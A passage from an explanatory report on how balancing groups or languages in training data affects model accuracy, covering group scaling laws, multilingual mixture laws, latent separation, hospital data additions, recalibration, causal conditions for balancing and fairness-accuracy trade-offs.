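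On all five datasets, overall loss was nearly flat across the middle range of group shares, but the loss for each group could vary considerably. On the two image datasets, overall loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set (CIFAR-4) and when older patients made up less than 20% (ISIC). Extreme mixes mattered less on the other three datasets, although the best mix always included some examples from both groups.

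The formula fitted to CIFAR-4 shows that overall error can stay nearly flat while one group's error changes. For 10,000 training images and a population with 10% animals, it gives an overall error rate of about 3.2% when animals make up 10% of the training set, 2.9% at 25% and 3.1% at 50%. The error rate on animals falls from about 14% to 9% and then 7%, while the rate on vehicles rises only from 2.0% to 2.7%. These figures are rough because quite different parameter values can fit the same results, and Rolf and colleagues warn against taking individual estimates literally.

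All the fitted exponents are well below 1, so the exact tie in the worked example does not apply here. They also differ between groups, so the simple formula for the best share is only approximate, and the best mix can change with dataset size. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* reports that its fits of the law changed greatly after small changes in method, most likely because some groups' performance did not depend on their share of the training data.

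The researchers also compared standard training with reweighting on all five datasets and with group DRO on the two image datasets. Both alternatives helped most when a group was very scarce. Group DRO could then also lower overall loss, for example when older patients made up less than 20% of the ISIC training set. The advantage over standard training shrank when the mix was well chosen. Reweighting had little effect on Mooc and Adult, and it raised the loss on Goodreads. Some of the benefit of these methods therefore seems to come from compensating for a poor mix, which a developer who can still collect data might avoid.

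### Forecasting the best mix from a pilot sample

A developer who wants to use the law before collecting a dataset has to estimate the law's parameters from a small sample. Rolf and colleagues simulated this by drawing a pilot sample of 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each genre, fitting the law, and calculating which mix should minimize the higher of the two group losses. They then drew a new training set with that mix and compared it with equal shares and with the population's shares (38% history and 62% fantasy).

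On average over ten trials, the forecast mix gave the lowest worst-group loss of the three, and its overall loss was no higher than that of the other two. But the groups' losses were still unequal, so a better mix was possible.

The forecasts were unstable. For a new training set of 5,000 reviews, the estimated best share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% across the ten pilot samples. The range was 0.01% to 5% for 10,000 reviews and 0.005% to 14% for 20,000. For 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the pilot sample, it ran from 0.002%, which is less than one review, to 82%, which is most of the dataset. Small errors in the fitted exponents have a larger effect when a developer extrapolates to much larger datasets. Collecting data in stages and refitting the law after each one would be safer than relying on a single forecast.

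When overall loss changes little across mixes of groups, such errors matter less for the population as a whole, but a group that receives almost no examples can still suffer. Rolf and colleagues recommend treating the forecast as one signal among many. They also note that collecting more data from a small group can burden its members with surveillance or bypass their consent, harms that scaling laws don't account for.

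### Balancing languages in large language models

Developers of multilingual language models face the same choice with far more data, and their groups are languages. English dominates online text, so sampling in proportion to the amount of text leaves little room for other languages. For the Japanese model in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), sampling every source at the same rate would have produced a mix with 91.1% English and 3.5% Japanese. The developers instead chose the rates by training small models on different mixes and comparing their results on Japanese tasks.

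Languages also have no obvious population shares. A developer could weight the languages by number of speakers, by expected use, or equally, and the best mix depends on that choice.

#### Sampling temperature

The usual way to balance languages is temperature sampling. If a language makes up a fraction *f* of the available text, its training share is

training share ∝ *f*^(1/*t*)

A temperature *t* of 1 keeps the original proportions, and higher temperatures move the shares towards equality. For two languages with 90% and 10% of the text, a temperature of 2 gives shares of 75% and 25%. These match the shares in the example of the 10% minority because the formula has the same form as Rolf and colleagues' solution. If σ² is equal for all languages and the available text matches the population's shares, the best temperature is *p* + 1.

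When one language dominates a corpus, even a small increase in sampling temperature can noticeably reduce its share. In a corpus of English and Southeast Asian languages, proportional sampling would give English 94.3%, according to *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), and a temperature of 1.21 lowers that to 89.7%. At a fixed temperature, English's share also falls as developers add languages, because each new language takes a share of the total.

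Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025), in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, measured the effect on individual languages. They trained models on nearly 50 billion tokens from Wikipedia and reported perplexity, which is another way to express average loss. Lower values are better:

| Language | Proportional | Temperature 1.43 | Temperature 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.37 | 7.47 | 8.42 |
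| Russian | 5.68 | 5.86 | 6.01 |
| French | 6.52 | 6.63 | 6.78 |
| German | 7.77 | 7.82 | 8.34 |
| Arabic | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.88 |
| Bulgarian | 6.59 | 6.30 | 5.92 |
| Telugu | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.22 |

Balancing made the model worse in the four languages with the most text and better in the other three. Whether average performance improved depends on how much each language counts. If all seven count equally, the average loss (the average log perplexity) falls by 0.012 at the moderate temperature and by 0.005 at the high one. If English counts for half and the other six share the rest, the average loss barely changes at the moderate temperature and rises by 0.05 at the high one. Podolskiy and colleagues cared most about the languages with plenty of text, so they chose not to give scarce languages extra weight.

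UniMax limits how often scarce text can repeat and divides the remaining training time equally among the other languages. In this test, it did worse than proportional sampling on every language in the table except Arabic, where its perplexity was only 0.02 lower.

#### How much English is too much?

As in the smaller experiments, results can change fairly little across the middle of the range. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the proportion of English. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, the average loss on the other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, even a 60% English share had little effect on the other languages.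 The amount of text in the other languages mattered more than their percentage of the total.

The mix of other languages can also affect English. In a separate test, the larger model always received 40 billion English tokens, and only the split of the remaining 60 billion changed. With 25 other languages in natural proportions, the model scored 50.1% on English benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when temperature sampling gave scarcer languages more of the text. With 400 languages, the scores were 49.6% and 42.1%. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages with plenty of text, such as German and French, whose share temperature sampling reduces. But with 25 languages, the model's loss (prediction error) on English was almost identical under the two methods, at 2.678 and 2.675, so the gap in benchmark scores may have another cause.

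#### When a language runs out of text

Rolf and colleagues' law assumes that a larger share means new examples. For a scarce language, it often means repeating the same text:

number of repetitions = training share × total training tokens ÷ unique tokens in the language

Earlier research on models trained on a single source found that repeating all the data up to about four times is nearly as good as using new data. A scarce source can be repeated many more times when it is mixed with plentiful text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models on such mixes, including limited German with unlimited English. The German loss was lowest when the German text was repeated up to 15 or 20 times. With more repetition, models began to memorise the German text and did worse on new German sentences, though the steady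 supply of new English text delayed this.

With 50 million German tokens, German performance was best when German made up 9.5% of the training mix for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. These shares give no weight to English. The larger model trained for about five times as long, so the German text was repeated roughly 20 times in both cases. A larger German share would make either model worse in both languages, and only more German text would help. Larger models overfitted the German text sooner, but still reached a lower loss when trained on a suitable mix.

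Sedova and colleagues built this into a scaling law in which repeated tokens count for less and less. When the number of repetitions *r* is large, the effective amount of German text approaches a ceiling:

effective tokens = unique tokens × (1 + *r*₁ × (1 − e^(−(*r*−1)/*r*₁)))

The fitted constant *r*₁ determines how quickly repetition loses its value. The researchers could estimate the law from small models and use it to predict good mixes for larger ones.

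#### Mixture scaling laws

Other laws aim to find the mix with the lowest average loss over many languages. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) groups 23 languages into five families and relates the loss on each family to its training share:

loss on a family = (loss predicted from model size and total data) × (family's training share)^(−γ)

If γ is the same for every family, each family's best share again follows a power rule and is proportional to (weight of the family × predicted loss)^(1/(γ+1)). The mixes that worked best for models with 85 million parameters also worked well at 1.2 billion, so developers could use less compute by choosing a mix with small models.

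This law assumes that languages help only others in the same family. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found an exception. They compared two models with the same amount of Chinese training text, where the rest of the text was mostly Spanish for one model and mostly Japanese for the other. The model with more Japanese had a lower loss on Chinese, probably because Chinese and Japanese share many written words. They therefore estimated how much each language helps every other one, and replaced a language's own share in the law with a sum of all languages' shares, each weighted by how much it helps that language.

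They used their law to choose a mix of ten languages and trained a model with 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. Each language counted equally:

| Mix | English share | Average loss per language |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions in FineWeb-2, a web corpus | 80.6% | 2.713 |
| Proportions in Common Crawl, a web archive | 61.4% | 2.549 |
| Temperature 2 | 13.2% | 2.468 |
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 2.444 |
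| Mix from the new law | 26.0% | 2.411 |

Moving from FineWeb-2's proportions to equal shares for each language lowered the average loss by 0.27, and the optimised mix lowered it by only another 0.03. The optimised mix gave French, Spanish and Malay 1.5% each, because a language can need little text of its own if other languages provide much of the same information.

The best mix was completely different when Cao and colleagues measured accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage. For five languages, the best mix under their law was 95.7% English, and the model trained on it averaged 35.6% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for equal shares. Random guessing among four endings would score 25%, so all these models were weak, and the 1.3-point gap comes from one model per mix. Still, the example shows that the lowest average loss and the highest average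 accuracy can require opposite mixes.

The law is also less well tested for the scarcest languages. In one set of tests with random mixes, the researchers excluded every mix in which a language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) studied mixes of different kinds of text and found that the best proportions shift as models grow. A mix extrapolated to a 700-million-parameter model beat the one that was best at 200 million. Small experiments remain useful, but developers may need to predict how the best mix changes with model size instead of copying the best mix from a small model.

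#### The cost of adding languages

A developer can also add languages to a model instead of changing the shares of those it already has. The model may then get worse at its existing languages, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) estimated the size of this effect from more than 8,400 small models. Adding a billion tokens in other languages helped with a language that had little text about as much as having 22% more text in that language, but for a language with plenty of text it did as much harm as losing 63% of that text.

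Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments for *ATLAS*, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, to find out how much extra computation would prevent this loss. They estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages needs 2.74 times as many training tokens and a model 1.4 times as large, or about 3.8 times as much computation. Each language then gets 32% less text than before, but learning from the other languages makes up for it. The estimate assumes that all languages get equal shares of the text and that there is enough text to avoid repetition. Multilingual training hurt English the most, because English gains less from other languages than they gain from English.

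In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a way to enlarge a model with little extra computation. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, but uses only some of them for each token. The researchers expanded the training data from 12 to 200 languages while keeping the amount of text per language the same. With 32 experts, loss on the original 12 languages rose 83% less than in an ordinary model. But in a case where the extra capacity brought the average loss back to its original level, many of the original languages were still worse off than before.

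## Why does more data from a group sometimes fail to help it?

Rolf and colleagues' scaling law relates a group's loss to the number of its own training examples, but for some groups that number hardly affects the loss. In those cases, a developer may pay to collect more examples from the group, or discard data from other groups to equalise their shares of the dataset, without making the model any better for the group.

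### Latent separation

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and its last layer makes a prediction from these numbers. In *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, Alloula and colleagues (2025) proposed the latent separation hypothesis, that a group's share of the training data matters only to the extent that the model represents the group's cases differently from other cases with the same label. If a chest X-ray model represents fluid around the lungs in the same way for men and women, it can learn to detect the fluid in women from images of men.

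A later version of the paper, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, illustrates this with red and green handwritten digits that a model classifies as even or odd. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the model represented red and green digits almost identically. Low and high digits have different shapes, and their representations were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. When the researchers varied each group's share of the training data, accuracy on each colour stayed roughly constant, but accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share approached zero. The two ways of dividing the digits had equal group sizes, label frequencies and initial accuracy, so these cannot explain the difference.

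#### Total variation distance and the bound

The researchers measured separation with total variation distance, which compares two distributions by finding the set of outcomes on which they disagree most:

total variation distance = largest value, over all sets *S*, of |probability of *S* in group 1 − probability of *S* in group 2|

Suppose that, among patients with fluid around the lungs, the representations of 60% of the women and 50% of the men fall in a certain region, and no other region shows a larger difference. The distance is then 0.1. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. The researchers compared groups separately within each label so that a disease being more common in one group would not count as separation.

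They then proved a limit on how much a group's accuracy can change. If the distance is at most ε for each label, and two models share the same representations but have different last layers, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Both changes are absolute values, and accuracy here means the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. For example, if ε = 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 11 points.

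The proof relies on the fact that a last layer divides the space of representations into a positive region and a negative one. A group's accuracy on positive cases is the fraction of them that fall in the positive region. By the definition of ε, this fraction differs by at most ε between the groups, so each group's fraction is also within ε of the fraction for everyone. The same applies to negative cases. Each group's accuracy is therefore within ε of overall accuracy under both models, so it can change by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

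The bound guarantees that a group's share matters little when separation is low, but it does not show that the share matters when separation is high. The measured distances are only a rough guide to ε. The researchers calculated the distance for each number in the representation and averaged the results, which can miss differences that appear only when several numbers are combined. Small samples, by contrast, make groups look further apart than they are.

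#### Tests on images and text

The researchers tested the hypothesis on the coloured digits and three real datasets: chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), images of skin lesions (HAM10000) and online comments (CivilComments). They trained a model on a random sample, then continued training it on 11 versions of a second dataset. Across these versions, a group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points while the dataset's size stayed fixed. Three initial models and three random data splits gave nine runs for each share.

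They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share increased. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, so going from no examples of a group to nothing else raised its accuracy by up to 14 points. The table gives the average gain for the two groups in each comparison when the researchers updated the whole network:

| Dataset | Groups divided by | Average gain in accuracy, 0 to 100% share |
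|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 12.9 points |
| Skin lesions | Location on the body | 8.2 points |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 points |
| Skin lesions | Age | 4.9 points |
| Comments | Whether they mention sexual orientation | 9.4 points |
| Comments | Whether they mention race | 3.7 points |
| Chest X-rays | View (front or side) | 3.4 points |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.9 points |
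| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 points |
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.3 points |

Random divisions of the data should have no effect, but they produced values between −1.0 and 0.8, so the last three rows are indistinguishable from zero. Updating only the last layer reduced every effect to 2 points or less.

Three common explanations did not reliably predict which groups would benefit. A group's scarcity in the initial training data was not significantly related to its gain in any of the real datasets. Groups with poor initial accuracy gained more on the comments and, to a lesser degree, on the chest X-rays, but not on the skin lesions. Label imbalance predicted gains only on the comments. Latent separation correlated with the effect of a group's share in all three datasets, but each correlation is based on only 5 to 10 ways of dividing the data.

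The researchers also trained a chest X-ray model with a penalty that made the groups' representations more alike. The penalty reduced the separation between groups by about 13%, and the average effect of a group's share of the training data fell from 1.0 point to zero. But overall accuracy fell by 5.7 points, from 79.4% to 73.7%.

Changing the mix had little effect on overall accuracy, which typically varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points across the shares tested on the real datasets. When the total amount of data is fixed, balancing that doesn't help the group mainly wastes the effort of finding the right examples. Discarding data to achieve the balance would have the further drawback of shrinking the training set.

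A developer can measure how far apart groups are in an existing model's representations before deciding which data to collect. In CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two radiology models trained on over a million images each, representations differed most by X-ray view and imaging procedure, and less by age, ethnicity and sex. As expected, balancing by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had almost no effect. Race was recorded only as white or non-white in this comparison, which could hide differences among the groups combined under "non-white". The researchers also warn that others could misuse such findings to justify not collecting data from marginalised groups.

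Examples from other groups can greatly help a group that a model serves badly. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a dataset of about 67,000 synthetic examples for training hate speech detectors, covering 34 targeted groups. For 12 groups, the researchers compared training on that group's examples alone with training on the whole dataset. The average F1 score was 55.6% with the group's own examples and 79.9% with the whole dataset. Some of this advantage may come from the full dataset's much larger size.

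### Adding patients from other hospitals

Developers who want more data from a group often have to get it from another source, where people may differ from those the model will serve. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital, or 1,000 more from the same one, and measured the change in accuracy for Black patients, white patients and a category called "Other". In another version, they added only the patients from one group.

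Adding the same data often helped some groups and harmed others. At one hospital, adding data from any source raised accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but almost always lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. At another, overall accuracy rose, but accuracy for Black and "Other" patients sometimes fell considerably, even when the added data came from the same hospital.

Tan and colleagues tested three ways of choosing which data to add. With logistic regression, none of them reliably predicted a group's gain:

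- how much the new data increased the group's share
- how many of the group's patients they added
- how similar the group's patients were at the two hospitals, which they measured by training a program to tell them apart

A model based on decision trees gave similar results. With a neural network that reads records in sequence, all three measures predicted gains for Black patients, but not consistently for other groups. Tan and colleagues also plotted the change in each group's accuracy against the change in overall accuracy and found no considerable trade-off.

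These null results are weak evidence that a group's share doesn't matter, because the estimates for minorities are very noisy. At one hospital, only 42 of 2,529 patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven. Tan and colleagues averaged over five splits of the data. If each split had tested different patients, the five together would still include only about 33 Black patients, and at 90% accuracy the standard error would be about 5 points. Even with paired comparisons, it could be hard to detect a real difference of a few points associated with a group's share.

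The problem is even clearer in a second dataset, from a Boston hospital. The models predicted death in hospital, and the researchers treated emergency, elective and urgent admissions as separate sources. The largest drop for any group, 4.2 points, came when they added emergency patients to the urgent-care data. The paper lists this drop under Black patients in one table and under Asian patients in another. There were 17 Black and 12 Asian urgent-care patients in total, so either way the drop amounts to less than one patient.

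Data from another hospital can also introduce a spurious cue. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that adding a second hospital's images often made disease detection worse, even when those images made the training set more similar to the test set. Images from each hospital have distinctive marks or other artefacts. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can use these artefacts to guess who has it. Balancing the data sometimes removed the cue and improved performance, but not always.

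### Mean discrepancy and recalibration

Tan and colleagues looked for another explanation in how often a model predicts the outcome for each group. They define mean discrepancy as

mean discrepancy = |fraction of positive predictions − fraction of positive labels|

If 20 of 100 patients in a group die and the model predicts 10 deaths, the mean discrepancy is 10 percentage points. The model must have made at least 10 mistakes, so its accuracy for the group cannot exceed 90%. In general,

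accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

A low discrepancy does not guarantee high accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If 20 people in a group of 100 die and a model predicts 20 deaths, all among people who survive, its discrepancy is zero but its accuracy is only 60%.

A group can have a large discrepancy if its base rate differs from that of the patients who make up most of the training set. New data can then help by moving the model's predictions towards the group's true rate, even if few of the new patients belong to the group. Across the hospitals, adding data that reduced a minority group's discrepancy tended to raise the model's accuracy for that group.

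Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. When an outcome is rare and a model seldom predicts it, almost all the model's mistakes are missed cases, so the mean discrepancy is nearly the same as the error rate. Mean discrepancy also doesn't help much in choosing a source, because Tan and colleagues' rule requires training a model with each candidate source and checking its predictions against the group's true outcomes. A developer who has those outcomes can measure accuracy directly.

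Recalibration is a more direct way to correct predicted risks. If a model assigns a 10% risk to patients of whom 20% die, recalibration raises the prediction to about 20%. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which adjusts predicted risks to match observed frequencies without ever ranking a lower-risk patient above a higher-risk one. They fitted the adjustment on 200 extra patients from the same mix of hospitals as the training data. The table shows the average change in accuracy after adding the best, median and worst source for each group:

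| Group | Source | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Best | +4.2 points | +3.4 points |
| Black | Median | +0.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Black | Worst | −4.1 points | −5.9 points |
| Other | Best | +6.1 points | +8.7 points |
| Other | Median | +1.2 points | +0.1 points |
| Other | Worst | −3.4 points | −13.0 points |
| White | Best | +2.3 points | +2.8 points |
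| White | Median | +0.7 points | +2.2 points |
| White | Worst | −3.4 points | +1.2 points |

Recalibration improved all three results for white patients but had mixed effects for other groups. Tan and colleagues write that combining recalibration with data addition improved the worst results, but their table shows the opposite for both minority categories. One likely reason is that most of the 200 patients were white, so recalibration mainly fitted their risks.

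Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing the right source matters more than recalibration. But they mainly compare the best source without recalibration to the worst source with it. The best source is also easy to identify only in hindsight, and some of its advantage will be luck, since it had the highest of several noisy results.

### Causal conditions for balancing to work

Balancing can also fail because it leaves a misleading pattern in the data or creates a new one. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) examined joint balancing, which changes the frequency of each combination of label and attribute until the two are statistically independent. It uses the same weights as the Kamiran and Calders scheme that Ionescu and colleagues tested.

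They built four tasks by adding an artificial cue to existing data. In the first, a model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was low or high, and the colour of a noisy strip at the top of the image usually gave away the answer. In the second, the model predicted from the text of an Amazon review whether readers found it helpful, and altered spellings of common words served as the cue. The other two tasks were harder versions of the digit task. The table compares accuracy on data with the training set's mix and on new data in which the cue is unrelated to the label:

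| Task and training data | Accuracy, training mix | Accuracy, cue unrelated to label | Worst-group accuracy, cue unrelated to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, only labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, fully balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second cue, balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
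| Digits with an entangled cue, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well on the basic digit task. The balanced model's accuracy should be about 88% whether or not colour predicts the label. Balancing therefore lowers overall accuracy by about 6 points if colour still predicts the label in the target population, but raises it by 16 points if colour no longer does.

On the reviews, balancing raised worst-group accuracy but made the model less accurate than it could have been. The reviews differ from the handwritten digits in the direction of cause and effect. A digit's label determines its shape, so a 7 looks like a 7 whatever the colour of the strip, whereas a review's text influences its label. Suppose reviews with a certain cue usually get poor ratings. One that readers still found helpful probably has unusually good text. Balancing removes the link between the cue and the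 label, but it does so by giving these exceptions more weight. Text with the cue then looks better on average than other text, although there was originally no difference.

For tasks like this, Schrouff and colleagues recommend training on the original data with a penalty that discourages predictions from depending on the cue. In their tests, this gave higher accuracy than using the same penalty on balanced data.

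In the third task, a green cross also predicted the label. Balancing the colours did not change this, and the model relied on the cross. Similarly, Wang and colleagues balanced men and women in photographs but left other cues, such as children, in place. In the fourth task, the colour depended on both the label and the attribute, so balancing the attribute could not separate the two. The model got every case in one group wrong.

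Schrouff and colleagues proved that balancing makes a model's error independent of the strength of the unwanted link, without losing useful information, if two conditions hold. First, among examples with the same label, the features relevant to the label must not depend on the attribute. The review task violates this condition. Second, among examples with the same attribute, the remaining features must carry no information about the label or the relevant features. The second cue and the entangled cue both violate this one. Balancing can still work when these conditions fail, and even when they hold, a model may learn features that mix relevant and irrelevant information.

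Developers rarely know the causal structure of real data. When Schrouff and colleagues balanced CelebA by gender and blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.4% to 67.4%, and accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 79.1% to 83.9%. The remaining gap between the two accuracies suggested that something else was misleading the model. Further tests pointed to another attribute related to hair colour but did not identify it.

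In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula and colleagues found that correcting for some groupings gave worse results than no correction. Sometimes fairness between one set of groups improved most when they corrected for a different set.

### Unequal task difficulty

A group whose cases are harder to classify may need more than an equal share of the training data. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) define the harder group as the one with lower accuracy after training on equal numbers. They tested this first on artificial data with male and female patients, and made the task harder for women by flipping some of their training labels. With no flipped labels, equal shares gave the highest overall accuracy and the smallest gap between the groups. As they flipped more labels, a single mix still gave the best result on both measures, but it contained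 more and more women.

They found a similar pattern in CelebA after equalising the number of blond and non-blond people of each gender. Men were harder to classify, and a training set with 80% men narrowed the accuracy gap by 3.4 points compared with equal shares, while overall accuracy rose by 0.45%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, women were slightly harder to classify, and the best mix was 60% women.

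In the group scaling law, these groups behave as if they had a larger σ², so extra examples help them more. But low accuracy does not always mean that more data will help. Extra examples can average out errors in the training labels, as in the artificial data, but they cannot help if the images do not contain enough information. This may be why poor initial accuracy predicted gains in only some of the tests of latent separation. Claucich and colleagues also note that a gap after balanced training can have other causes, such as less variety in one group's training examples.

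Rebalancing training data can reduce the gap between groups for one attribute without removing it for another, even on the same task. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) varied the sex and age of the patients in their training data and tested the models on balanced data. Differences in results between men and women mostly followed each sex's share of the training data, and adding male patients improved results for men even when women remained the majority. But younger patients always had the best results, whatever the age mix.

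Some gaps come from the test data rather than the training data. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect a collapsed lung using two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained the models on one collection, with equal numbers of men and women, and tested them on the other. Large gaps between the sexes appeared only when they tested on the NIH images, whichever collection they had used for training. Cropping the images to exclude the breasts did not close the gap. If the cause lies in how the NIH images were selected or labelled, adding more women to the training set will not remove the gap.

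## When must overall accuracy fall?

Whether balancing has to reduce overall accuracy depends on why the model makes more mistakes for one group than for another. Chen and colleagues split a group's error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the available features. If 10% of loan applicants with identical records default, a lender that approves them all is wrong about 10% of them, however much training data it has. Bias is error in a model's typical prediction, which is the most common answer among models trained on different samples. It comes from using a model unsuited to the task, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance arises when individual models depart from the typical prediction because of the examples they were trained on. If the typical prediction is wrong, such a departure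 corrects a mistake, so the exact formula subtracts these cases.

More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and better features reduce noise. None of these has to make predictions worse for another group. Overall accuracy conflicts with equal error rates when the developer cannot improve predictions for the worse-served group any further. Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their error rates only with new information or by adding bias or variance.

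Suppose a majority group makes up 90% of the population and a minority group 10%, and the lowest possible error is 5% for the majority and 20% for the minority. The best overall error is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Equal error rates would require an error of at least 20% in both groups, so overall accuracy would fall by at least 13.5 points and neither group would get better predictions. If the goal is instead to make worst-group accuracy as high as possible, overall accuracy does not have to fall, because the minority's predictions are already as good as the features allow.

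### Three studies of where errors come from

Chen and colleagues applied this analysis to data on income, deaths in intensive care and book reviews. On the Adult income data, a random forest that did not use people's sex as an input had an error rate 8.5 points higher for men than for women, with a margin of error of 6.9 points. But it missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this gap by 40%, which suggests that much of it came from variance.

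The researchers fitted curves to the results and estimated that, even with unlimited data, the sexes would differ by about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 in false positives. One estimate put the lowest achievable error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, so noise probably explains part of the difference. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. The researchers suggested that more detailed job categories might help.

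The intensive-care study used clinical notes from 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital to predict who would die there. White patients made up 70.8% of the data but did not have the lowest error, and Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates despite similar death rates. Errors fell in all five ethnic groups as the training set grew. Among cancer patients, error rates still ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups, so it was natural to target these patients when collecting more examples or features.

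The last study predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. The average squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted curves suggested that collecting more examples for the less represented gender could eliminate this gap. Such forecasts are uncertain because they depend on the level at which the curve flattens, which is hard to estimate from a limited sample.

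### When groups need different rules

Unlimited data cannot remove a conflict between groups if one rule has to serve both. Suppose half of each group has a certain feature. People with the feature are positive if they belong to the 90% majority and negative if they belong to the 10% minority. Everyone without it is negative. A model that cannot see group membership must treat everyone with the feature alike:

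| Prediction for people with the feature | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Positive or negative at random | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Negative | 50% | 0% | 45% |

Standard training chooses the positive prediction and is wrong about 5% of people. If the developer gives the minority a total weight *w*, the weighted error is *w*/2 for the positive prediction and (1 − *w*)/2 for the negative one. Training therefore switches to the negative prediction once *w* exceeds one half, and overall error jumps from 5% to 45%. When the two groups have equal weight, both rules have the same weighted error, so chance differences in the training sample can determine which one the model learns. Tossing a coin for each person to choose between the two rules raises worst-group accuracy from 50% to 75%, but lowers overall accuracy by 20 points.

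Real tasks usually have many features, and only a few of them may predict different labels in different groups, so the change is likely to be smaller and more gradual. A spurious cue can create a similar conflict, but a model can avoid it by learning features that predict the label in every group, and this example has no such features.

The conflict disappears if the model can use group membership. It can then apply the right rule to each group and make no mistakes, whatever the weights. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the original errors were bias, because the feature and the group together determine the label.

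#### Limits on using group membership

The law may prevent a model from using group membership. Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, note that US lenders, with some exceptions, may not ask for or consider an applicant's race. They estimated the accuracy of the best possible model with and without the sensitive attribute. When they required equal accuracy and equal false positive rates across groups, hiding the attribute lowered overall accuracy by a further 3 points on Adult and 10 points on a dataset of law students.

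Splitting the data by group can also reduce accuracy when groups are small. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, error rates rose for both because neither model could learn from the other group's examples. Adding group membership as a feature of a shared model avoids splitting the data, but the model still needs enough minority examples to learn where the groups differ.

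A developer can also use group membership during training but withhold it when the model makes decisions. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows how this can go wrong, using simulated hiring data in which past decisions depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. A model trained to hire men and women at similar rates, but not given their sex when making decisions, used hair length as a substitute. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom that model would have rejected.

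A rule with a separate threshold for each sex would instead hire the most experienced men and the most experienced women. Lipton and colleagues proved that, among rules that select the same fraction of each group, the best rule that uses group membership is at least as accurate as any rule that does not.

### Unequal base rates and demographic parity

Demographic parity can reduce accuracy even for a model that never makes a mistake. Suppose a lender can predict perfectly who will repay, and the base rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Parity requires the same approval rate *r* in both. If *r* is between 20% and 50%, the lender has to reject some people in group A who would repay and approve some in group B who would not:

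loss of overall accuracy = share of A × (50% − *r*) + share of B × (*r* − 20%)

| Approval rate | Error in A | Error in B | Overall loss, equal groups | Overall loss, 90% A and 10% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 15 points | 27 points |
| 35% | 15% | 15% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 50% | 0% | 30% | 15 points | 3 points |

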